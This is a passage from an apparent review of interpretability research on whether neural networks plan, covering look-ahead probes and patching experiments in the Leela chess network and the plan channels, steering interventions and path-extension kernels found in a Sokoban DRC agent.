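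The random network is a weak baseline for look-ahead, because a probe on the trained network might infer the rook move from facts about the current position, such as which squares near the king are open to attack. The puzzle filter makes this somewhat less likely. Little Demon 2 gives the 3rd move a probability of at most 10% even after the first two moves have been played, so the move isn't obvious to a simple chess player. A fairer baseline would be a probe given the current board and every attack and defence on it.

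The researchers also have not directly shown that Leela uses the information the probe reads. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but random changes did similar harm. The researchers have no result in which adding a vector from the probe makes Leela prepare a different later move. Leela likely does use the information, because the probe and the ablation involve the same pair of squares in the same part of the network. A direct test would alter the decoded later move and check whether Leela's present move changes as a result.

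### Sacrifices and the missing reply

In the example, the first two moves both land on g6, because Black takes the knight there. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The weaker network seems to miss sacrifices most often, so filtering with it selected for them.

When Jenner and colleagues looked separately at puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares, most effects were weaker but similar in kind. The result for L12H12 reversed, however, with zeroing the weight between the 3rd and 1st target squares now having less effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The head as a whole also mattered much less, and it may do something else in these positions. The researchers checked whether it carries information from the 3rd target square to the 2nd instead, but that weight mattered even less.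 So the 3rd target square matters beyond sacrifices, but the best evidence about how its information reaches the 1st move comes mostly from positions like the example.

All these puzzles are also ones that Leela solves, though Sandmann and colleagues later found similar signs of look-ahead in puzzles it gets wrong.

Patching the square where the opponent's reply lands has little effect when that square differs from the player's own target squares. This is surprising, since the rook mate works only because the pawn leaves h7, and anyone calculating the line has to consider that capture. Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The replies in this dataset are obvious, so the network may need little computation to find them. Or, without information about the opponent's best reply, the network may still rate the first move highly, because removing the best answer to a move rarely makes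 that move look worse.

The second explanation works for many positions but is hard to apply to the example, where the reply makes the rook move possible. A third possibility is that Leela spreads information about the reply across many squares, so patching one square at a time would miss it.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found the same thing in longer lines. The opponent's 2nd and 4th moves had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles where they landed on different squares from the other moves. But probes could identify those squares with high accuracy, especially in layer 13. Leela therefore represents the replies in some form, even though patching doesn't show that it uses them.

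This makes it less plausible that Leela plays out the line move by move on an internal board. If it did, the pawn capture should matter about as much as the rook move that depends on it. This doesn't count against look-ahead in the sense used here.

### Lines of five and seven moves

Cruz used the same network to test how far ahead it looks. He reused the existing dataset for lines of three and five moves, and added 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves, four of them by the player. Because the results depended heavily on which moves share a square, Cruz labelled each puzzle by the squares where its moves land, numbering the squares in order of appearance. The example is a 112 puzzle because its moves land on g6, g6 and h4. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares is a 123.

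Patching the target square of the 5th move had a noticeable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. Its size depended on the pattern made by the last three moves:

| Last three target squares | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last square | Five-move example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong | 11223 |
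| A, B, C | The three moves land on three different squares | Moderate | 11234 |
| A, C, C | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | Weak | 11233 |

The same order holds for the 3rd move in three-move puzzles, but only partly for the 7th move, where the first two patterns have about the same effect.

Cruz concludes that Leela considers moves up to the 7th, but the evidence for the 7th move is weak. Patching its target square had a small effect, and the probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. The evidence for the 5th move is much stronger.

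In these longer lines, L12H12 again carries information directly to the 1st move's target square. It does so from the 5th move's target square in 11223 and 11234 puzzles, and from the 7th in a few groups of seven-move puzzles. Cruz takes this to mean that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever in the line the pattern occurs. Some groups don't fit this hypothesis. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head mostly draws on the 3rd move's target square, although the hypothesis predicts the 5th.

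L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate. In five-move puzzles without a mate, another head, L12H17, plays a larger role, and carries information almost exclusively from the 3rd target square to the 1st. In three-move puzzles of the types 122 and 123, no single head stands out. The knight puzzle is both a 112 and a mate, which makes it about the most favourable example one could choose for L12H12. (Cruz also tested positions with two promising lines, which bears on whether Leela compares alternatives.)

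### Look-ahead or a complicated pattern?

A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues objected that the results could be explained by pattern recognition. On this view, Leela has learned that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-column. It has also learned that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would have to track whether h4 is available, so disturbing h4 would harm its play, as the experiments found. But it would have learned each tactic from many examples, and it would miss any combination absent from its training.

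Jenner replied that the two descriptions are ends of a spectrum. A network could learn this pattern for these exact squares, for any rook mate along the h-column, for rook mates in general, or for any move that traps a valuable piece. The more cases a single mechanism covers, the more it resembles a general method of considering future moves. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because its attention heads play similar roles across a wide range of positions.

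The pattern still involves look-ahead if part of it represents that the rook can mate from h4. The objection is about how general the mechanism is, and Cruz's results on that are mixed. L12H12 has a similar function at different distances into the future, which suggests a shared mechanism, but it depends on captures and checkmates in a way that a general procedure for following moves would not.

The reader proposed an experiment that could help settle the question. It would train a network both to choose moves and to detect forced checkmates. The checkmate examples would omit one tactic that the move examples include, so the network would learn every correct move in the tactic without learning that it ends in mate. If the network can follow its own moves forward, it should detect the mate anyway. Jenner expected it to succeed with a narrow tactic, but was much less sure about a broad one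 such as all mates along the back row.

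## Does the Sokoban agent hold a plan, and does changing the plan change what it does?

Researchers have altered the later moves decoded from a Sokoban agent's activations and observed how its play changed, a direct test that the Leela experiments lack. The activations have the same layout as the board, so a probe can read the agent's apparent plan, and an experimenter can alter it, one square at a time.

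The levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. When the player walks into a box, the box moves one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. Many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never come out, and a box at the entrance to a corridor may cut off everything beyond it. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step. The step penalty rewards speed, but a hasty push can make the level impossible to finish.

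The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Its core has three recurrent layers. Each layer has a memory, called the cell state, which holds 32 numbers for every square and carries over from one step to the next. To update a square, a layer draws on the square itself and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. (It also receives a summary of the whole board, so distant squares can affect each other quickly.)

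The network runs through all three layers three times before each action. If i(t) is the encoded board at step *t*, and *f* is one pass through the layers, the state *s* changes like this:

s(t, 0) = s(t−1, 3)

s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n−1)), for n = 1, 2, 3

Each pass is called a "tick". After the third tick, further layers turn the state into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. Nothing in the design simulates moves or searches through them. The agent is model-free, like the foraging agents, and learned by trial and error.

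Bush and colleagues trained their copy for 250 million steps, and it solves 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about 2 billion steps, and it solves 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of a "medium" set, which Guez and colleagues made by removing levels that earlier agents could solve.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that an agent that plans should cope with new levels, learn from few examples and do better with more time. Their DRC solved 99% of test levels, against 96% for the next best network. When it had trained only on levels with four boxes, its performance dropped by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

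To test the effect of extra time, researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps, usually called thinking steps, at the start of a level. The DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. The board and the weights stay the same during these steps, so the gain must come from changes in the hidden state.

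Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same. Six thinking steps let their agent solve an extra 4.7% of levels, and the gain was slightly smaller with sixteen. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an early success is a trap. On levels that the agent solves only with the six extra steps, it pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it doesn't have them.

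We would expect all this from an agent that plans, but a rule of thumb could also need several ticks to compute. For example, information about a far corner of the board might take time to arrive. Taufeeque and colleagues doubt this explanation because the summary of the whole board already carries information across quickly, and a non-recurrent network that draws on a much wider area in each pass plays worse. They call this weak evidence and don't rule out heuristics that take several steps.

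### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these loops on medium levels and suspected that their agent was looping to gain extra computation.

The timing of the loops fits this explanation, since most begin in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push does the most damage. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these early loops. In another test, when the agent was about to start a loop of *N* steps, the researchers made it stand still for *N* steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it would have after the loop for at least 30 steps, which is the median solution length in the training levels.

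The non-recurrent network almost never paces, although it is the weaker player, which is evidence against the idea that the agent paces because it is badly trained. The non-recurrent network has no memory, so if it returned to the same position it would repeat the same moves and get stuck. Training can evidently remove loops when they do enough harm.

The researchers also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, but the total number of steps they spent standing still or in loops stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that most loops serve to gain time, though some may be accidents.

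Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate, which is best read as a claim about what training rewarded. When they trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a loop, its F1 (a measure of accuracy explained below) was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. So there is little sign that the agent represents that it is pacing.

### Two maps of arrows

To find out what the extra computation produces, Bush and colleagues guessed how a plan might look inside a network whose memory has the shape of the board. They defined two labels for each square:

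- *Agent approach direction* is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next enters the square, and so which side it will enter from. If it won't enter the square again, the label is "never".
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. If it won't push a box off the square again, the label is "never".

Take a single row of five squares, with the agent on the first, a box on the third and a target on the fifth. The agent needs three moves to the right. Before it starts, the labels are as follows:

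| | 1 (agent) | 2 | 3 (box) | 4 | 5 (target) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent approach | never | right | right | right | never |
| Box push | never | never | right | right | never |

Once the agent has stepped onto square 2, that square's label changes to "never", because the labels cover only future moves. Researchers can therefore fill in the labels only after the episode ends.

The agent label describes entering a square and the box label describes leaving it, because the agent pushes a box off a square by entering that square. Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. Their smallest probes decoded these less well, though the difference was small for boxes.

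These smallest probes, called 1x1 probes, use only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. They are linear and have five possible outputs, so each has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A larger 3x3 probe also uses the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. The researchers fitted the probes to 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted probes of both sizes to the raw board.

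On most boards, the right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could score a high accuracy without finding any arrows. Bush and colleagues therefore report the macro F1. For each answer, precision is the share of the probe's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of its true occurrences that the probe finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

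For "up" in the box probe on layer 2, precision is 0.905 and recall is 0.920, which gives an F1 of 0.913. The macro F1 is the plain average over the five answers, so "never" counts for no more than "up". Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues give for each answer yields these results:

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent approach, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
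| Agent approach, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The agent's memory for a single square thus contains a lot of information about what will happen there, and adding the neighbouring squares helps the probe only a little. Neighbours help the raw-board probes much more, because those probes have to compute the answer themselves.

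The gap between 0.93 and 0.25 is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline uses only the raw contents of one square, such as a wall or a box, while the agent's memory for that square can reflect the whole board. That memory might still hold only a present fact, such as "this square lies between a box and the nearest target", rather than a plan.

The probes are less likely to be picking up a simple fact of this kind because they can predict moves far ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on all three layers together, and their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets. The mistakes were mostly in how the agent would walk between pushes, with far fewer in the routes for the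 boxes. Bush and colleagues think this suggests that the agent mainly plans for the boxes and fits its own movements around them.

For a single box, a map of arrows is a plan in the sense of a sequence of future actions, since following the arrows from the box gives every push in order. But the map doesn't show which box the agent will push first. Taufeeque and colleagues' probes provide some of this missing information by predicting which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

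### How the decoded plan changes with time and training

If thinking steps help because the agent uses them to plan, the decoded plan should improve during them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels and in all three layers. *Model-Free Planning*, a plain-language summary of this work, argues that an agent that merely looked up a remembered response would have no reason to improve this way.

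The F1 measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent goes on to do, not how good the plan is. It would also rise over time for an agent that gradually settled on a bad push. The claim that the plans improve also relies on the extra levels the agent solves.

In another experiment, which connects the two more closely, Bush and colleagues built levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end. A second target sits at the mouth of the corridor, with another box beside it and the agent next to that box. The obvious first move is to push the nearby box onto the nearby target, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to push the box aside instead.

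There were 80 levels for each length of corridor. The agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of them as the corridor grew:

| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the agent's decoded path at first led straight into the nearby box. During the thinking steps, a path extended backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the first part of the plan changed and the agent pushed the box aside. A process that extends a path by a few squares at a time would take longer for a longer corridor, while a fixed rule such as "never block a corridor" would not obviously do so.

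The agent tends to pace in loops when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves faster than usual. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe had an F1 of 51% when a loop began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without a loop. F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. However, the researchers matched these steps by time, not by plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve, which could explain the faster rise.

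Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through training. They saved a copy after every million steps for the first 50 million, fitted new probes to each copy, and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. Copies with more readable plans gained more from the thinking steps. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, since many abilities improve together early in training. An untrained agent's wandering is also hard to predict from any activations, which would lower the early probe scores even if nothing inside the agent had changed. In a second, more specific comparison, the copies whose decoded plans improved most during the thinking steps also solved more levels because of them.

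### Steering the agent along a worse route

None of this shows that the agent acts on the arrows. To test that, Bush and colleagues wrote new arrows into its memory. A 1x1 probe has a vector *w* of 32 numbers for each answer, and the intervention adds this vector to the cell state *g* of one square:

g′ = g + w

The experiment used two kinds of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the first kind, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the second, three boxes sit right beside targets and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

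The intervention had two parts. The short-route part added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. The directional part added the vector for a direction at the start of the long route. For walking, the researchers added it to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped there. For pushing, they added it to the box's starting square until the box moved. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the tests with vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

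| Layer altered | Agent takes the long path (probe / random) | Box takes the long route (probe / random) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly beat the random ones, but random vectors sometimes worked too. Each random-vector figure is an average over five vectors, and for walking their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some random vectors probably disturbed the short route enough that the agent took the long one, the only route left.

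The vector for "never" has a related problem. The agent never enters a wall, so the probe can get many squares right just by detecting walls, and its vector may partly mean "there is a wall here". If so, adding it along the short route would change the agent's representation of the current board, and a sensible agent would take the long route even if the intervention hadn't directly edited its plan. The random vectors don't control for this.

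Leaving out the short-route part avoids the problem. When Bush and colleagues left it out, steering succeeded less often, but the drop was much larger for walking than for pushing. The agent's walking route seems to depend more on which squares to avoid. So the success rates for boxes, though lower, are the better evidence that the arrows themselves guide the agent.

### Why the later plan matters

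An added vector might push the agent onto the long path without changing its plan, just as the vector in the maze only raised the score of "east". To check, Bush and colleagues decoded the plan again after four steps. In the examples they show, the arrows now follow the long path.

Some of this change is automatic, as it was in the warehouse, because the probe tends to read "down" wherever the researchers add the vector for "down". The squares they didn't alter are more informative. On the long route, the researchers marked only the first square, so the arrows further along must come from the agent's own computation, which continued the plan from the new arrow. Bush and colleagues illustrate this with examples but don't report how often it happens.

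Another experiment comes closest to the test that is missing for Leela. It used 200 levels with a blockable corridor, like those described above. Without thinking steps, the agent solves none of them. The researchers added a single arrow on the target at the corridor's mouth, to represent the agent walking into the corridor later. They didn't mark any square as "never" or touch the nearby box. In layer 2, this was highly successful, and the agent pushed the box out of the way and solved levels it would otherwise have lost.

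Here, changing a later step changes the current one for the right reason, because the agent can't walk into the corridor if a box is blocking it. The intervention is unlikely to be simply biasing the agent towards one move, since in the example that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the added arrow points up but the push that saves the level goes right.

The effect depends on the layer. In layer 2, an arrow for pushing the nearby box aside did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, it worked much better than the arrow in the corridor. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned steps in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and that by layer 3 it's too late for a new walking arrow to change the plan for the box.

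### Interventions in ordinary levels

Taufeeque and colleagues object that Bush and colleagues tested their interventions only on handmade toy levels. They ran their own on positions from 1,000 medium levels. In these, adding a fixed multiple of the probe's vector made the agent act at random, so they used the smallest change that would do the job. If *p* is the probe's vector for an answer and *h* the activations, the probe's score is h·p. To raise it to a chosen level α, they set

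h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) p / ‖p‖²

For example, let p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 5. The score is 3, so it has to rise by 2. Since ‖p‖² is 25, the formula adds 2/25 of *p*, or (0.24, 0.32). The new activations are (1.24, 0.32), and their score is 5. If the score had already been 5 or more, the formula would have changed nothing.

Changing a box's direction with this method succeeded 49.3% of the time on average (24,000 data points) and 82.5% of the time in the best case (8,000 data points). The best case appears to count a position as a success if any of the alternative directions worked, which would explain why it has a third as many data points. Changing the agent's own direction had much less effect, as one would expect if the agent's route mostly follows from its plan for the boxes.

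The average is well below most of the rates in the toy levels. Those levels always offered a second route that worked, while in ordinary levels many alternative pushes don't lead to a solution. Still, the result shows that the arrows affect play in ordinary levels too. Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as conclusive evidence that the agent represents and uses a plan.

They also found that the agent doesn't keep a plan for long if a better one is available. In one level with two equally good paths, the undisturbed agent walked three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the researchers wrote either path into its memory on the first step, it followed that path to the end. In a nearly empty level, they wrote in a roundabout route for a box, and the agent followed it for the four steps that they kept up the intervention. When they stopped on the fifth step, it switched to a shorter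 route.

So the agent doesn't store a finished plan and then carry it out. It keeps recomputing the plan at every tick, and the memory gives each new computation a starting point. (Bush and colleagues show many more examples of plans that change midway, which bear on whether the agent compares alternatives.)

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the computation works on boards larger than those the agent trained on. The recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but the layers that choose the action accept only the original size. The researchers replaced these final layers with probes that read the next action from each square, then combined the readings into one choice. On medium levels, this choice matched that of the original layers on 77.9% of steps. With no further training of its recurrent layers, the modified agent solved 64 of 484 published levels that were larger in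 both dimensions, including some with three to four times the area and number of boxes. One of the solved levels took 128 thinking steps. The agent failed most of the larger levels, but memorised responses to small boards would have solved hardly any.

### Networks without memory, and another game

These findings don't seem to depend entirely on the DRC's unusual design. Bush and colleagues trained another version with nine layers and only one tick per step, and they could also read and alter its plans. Its box routes were readable in layers 6 to 8. The probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8, but steering the box worked much better in layer 6. The later layers may hold a copy of the plan that no longer affects where the box goes.

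They also examined a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. A ResNet is a common type of network that has no recurrent memory, so it computes everything afresh at each step. The box routes became more readable up to about block 10 and the agent's own route up to about block 16, after which both became less readable. This looks like the DRC's gradual improvement, but over layers instead of ticks.

The steering results are harder to interpret. Both kinds of intervention were very successful in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan there and refines it afterwards. But after one block, a square's activations can reflect only the area around it, so a vector from this block may mostly describe the present board. Steering with it might work by making the network respond as if the board were different.

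Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in their own ResNet. A probe on all its blocks together reached an F1 of 84.5% for box directions and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The decoded plans didn't improve from one step to the next because the network has no memory. So a network without recurrence can represent a long plan, but it can't use extra steps to refine that plan.

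The evidence from a second game is much thinner. In Mini PacMan, an agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing a pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on 13-by-13 mazes and first looked for the same approach directions as in Sokoban, but found little sign of them. After some experimentation, they tried labels that cover only the next 16 steps. Probes on single squares could then predict which squares the agent would visit, but probes needed information from neighbouring squares to predict the approach direction too.

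The decoded paths often led to a pill or a ghost the agent could eat, and large parts changed as the game went on. A fixed limit of 16 steps may therefore only approximate what the agent represents. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They chose the 16-step labels by trial and error. They also report no interventions, so although they decoded a likely future in this game, they haven't shown that the agent uses it.

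## How does the Sokoban agent build its plan?

A probe can read the Sokoban agent's plan without showing how the agent made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the procedure in the network's weights in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They used the agent from the group's earlier probing study. Because the weights are the same for every board, an explanation based on them should also hold for boards that nobody has tested.

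The agent is small enough to reverse-engineer. It has 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues on their work.

### Channels that store the plan

Each of the agent's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the map formed by taking the same one of those numbers from every square, so the agent has 96 channels.

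The researchers examined the channels of the hidden state, which is each layer's output. It has the same size as the cell state and feeds into the next layer and into the same layer's next tick. Most of the information from earlier steps travels through the hidden state. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels.

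They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Squares on a path, with two or more directions mixed |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
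| Entities | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If the channel for pushing a box right is strongly active on a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. (Some channels use negative numbers for this, and many draw their map a square or so out of place. The researchers corrected for both.)

One arrow per square isn't enough when, for example, one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down. The agent handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels, with three of each for downward pushes. Before the first box crosses, "right" is active in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. The short-term "right" also keeps the short-term "down" switched off. Once the first box has moved on, this inhibition ends and "down" passes from the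 long-term channel into the short-term one. Bush and colleagues' probe labels record only the next push off each square, so they leave out the second box's push.

Taufeeque and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the channels predict moves. The AUC is the chance that a channel is more active on a random square where its move will happen than on a random square where it won't, so random guessing would score 50%. The short-term channels score above 95% for moves in the next ten steps. The long-term channels approach or pass that level for later moves, up to about 50 steps ahead.

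### Extending a path from both ends

The weights that connect one channel to another form a small table called a kernel, with one weight for a square and one for each of its eight neighbours. To update a channel on a square, the network multiplies another channel's values on these nine squares by the matching weights and adds the results.

Kernels of four kinds build a path:

- *Input kernels* start it. They mark squares along a channel's direction from a box, and against that direction from a target. The channel for "right" therefore becomes active on a box's square and to the left of a target.
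- *Linear extension kernels* lengthen the path by a square in the same direction. Some work forward from the box and others backward from the target.
- *Turn kernels* pass activation from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. Their weights are smaller, so the path tends to go straight until something stops it.
- *Stopping kernels* add negative values at walls, at targets and next to boxes, so that the path doesn't run through them.

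In a simplified example of how they work together, a box stands on square 1 and the target is square 6. There are walls below squares 1 to 4 and to the right of square 5. The agent can walk around to the left and above, but the example covers only the box's movement.

| 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| wall | wall | wall | wall | 6 (target) |

Let R(s) and D(s) be the activations for "right" and "down" on square *s*. At each tick, the new values are

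R(s) ← R(s) + R(left of s) + R(right of s) + ½ D(right of s) − stop

D(s) ← D(s) + D(above s) + D(below s) + ½ R(left of s) − stop

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The terms with ½ are the turns. For instance, if a box on square 5 will go down, then pushing right from square 4 is a way to get it there. "Stop" is 2 wherever a push would hit a wall or move the box off the target, and 0 elsewhere. These weights are invented, and turns from down to right are left out.

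| Tick | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
| --- | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| 1 | → 1 | | | | ↓ 1 | |
| 2 | → 1 | → 1 | | → 0.5 | ↓ 1 | |
| 3 | → 1 | → 1 | → 1 | → 1 | ↓ 1 | |

At tick 1, the input kernels mark "right" on the box and "down" on the square above the target. At tick 2, the forward kernel extends the path to square 2, while the turn kernel works backward from square 5 and marks "right" on square 4 at half strength. Without the stop signal, the forward kernel would also mark "down" on the target, which would push the box off it. At tick 3, the two ends meet on square 3, and "right" on square 4 reaches full strength. The plan is now four pushes right and one down. The same rules would need five ticks to reach the last push if they worked only forward from the box.

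The real agent is more complicated. Each layer has its own copy of the plan, so the network has up to nine rounds of computation to extend the path before each action. When several routes are possible, the network also has to prune dead ends, and one direction has to suppress the others.

Bush and colleagues had already seen paths grow from both ends in the plans they decoded with probes, which they called parallelised bidirectional planning. They note that Sokoban suits this method unusually well, and that one of the strongest Sokoban programs without deep learning also plans forward and backward. The kernels provide a mechanism for this growth from both ends.

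It is easy to miss with probes alone that the agent plans from both ends. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and the research question Bush and colleagues had studied, but not the answers. The groups recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They were good at finding what to probe for but didn't discover the planning from both ends.

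### From the path to the next move

Besides a path for the box, the plan needs a path for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so one kernel copies the "down" path for boxes into a channel for the agent, shifted up by one square. The agent's channels also have their own extension kernels, which build a path from the agent to the box.

Four of the next-action channels, one per direction, then pick out the arrow on the agent's own square. Another four spread that direction over the whole board, where the final layers read it.

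After the move, the network receives the new board. The input kernels detect the new positions of the agent and boxes and add values of the opposite sign to the path channels. This erases the arrow that the agent has just followed, so the plan gets shorter from the front as the agent carries it out.

### Do the channels hold what their labels suggest?

People sorting channels by eye may see the patterns they hope to find, so Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels in several ways. In one check, they tried to predict each channel's activations from simple features of each square. Some features described the present, such as whether the square holds a box, and others described future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations when future moves were included, and 21% without them. For entity channels, which should depend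 only on the present, the average correlation was 77% with future moves and 71% without them.

This is a useful contrast, but like the raw-board probes for single squares, the present-only version ignores the rest of the board.

A stronger test asks which channels carry the plan from one step to the next. The researchers took a group of channels and replaced their stored values with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still contribute whatever the network can work out in a single step, but they lost anything it had built up over several. On medium levels, this had the following effect:

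| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

The last row controls for the number of channels, since clearing 59 would probably do more damage than clearing 37 whatever they contained. Clearing path channels is still about four times as harmful. This result concerns storage and doesn't show that the other channels are unimportant. They include the next-action channels, which the agent needs but can refill at every step. Because the 10.5% figure is above zero, some lasting information is probably stored outside the path channels.

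### Channels compared with probes

If the labels are right, changing a path channel should redirect the agent. The researchers tested this on 10,000 positions and compared the results with those of their earlier probes:

| What they altered | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

All four figures count a position as a success if the agent could be redirected in at least one alternative direction. This criterion is lenient because a failure in one direction doesn't show that the plan has no influence. In their probing study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent tended to resist changes that would push a box straight into a dead end. Averaged over all directions, the agent probe succeeded only 7.1% of the time.

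For boxes, the channels did only slightly better than the probe. The margins of error overlap, and the scores come from separate experiments. For the agent's own moves the difference is large. The score of 53.2% may even understate the channels' influence, because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the positions where it was. (Altering the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but that says little about planning, since the final layers read the action from them.)

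Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan. Suppose one channel drives the agent and a second tends to be active at the same time but doesn't affect the agent's moves. A probe trained to predict moves may well use both, with weights p = (1, 1). The smallest change that raises the probe's score by 2 adds 1 to each channel, so half of the change has no effect on the moves. A researcher who knew which channel drives the agent would add the full 2 to that one. In a real network, changing the second channel may also disturb something else.

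So a probe's accuracy can correctly reflect what the activations contain even when its direction works poorly for changing them. The agent probe's low score was at least partly due to the probe itself, so it would have been wrong to conclude from that score that the agent makes little use of its planned route.

### Why the plan fades on large boards

The account also explains why the agent couldn't solve some mazes larger than its training boards, even with the action-reading probes that let it play on boards of any size. The mazes, which Taufeeque and colleagues had found earlier, included a zigzag corridor on a 16-by-16 board and a 40-by-40 board that requires a long path with a wrong turn along the way. When the researchers drew the box channels, they saw the path fade out after 10 to 15 squares.

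An example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. If each extension passes on 85% of the activation, only about 9% is left after 15 squares (0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.09). If all the weights involved were 20% larger, each extension would pass on 102%, and the path would no longer fade. The network's limits on activations would keep the activation from growing forever.

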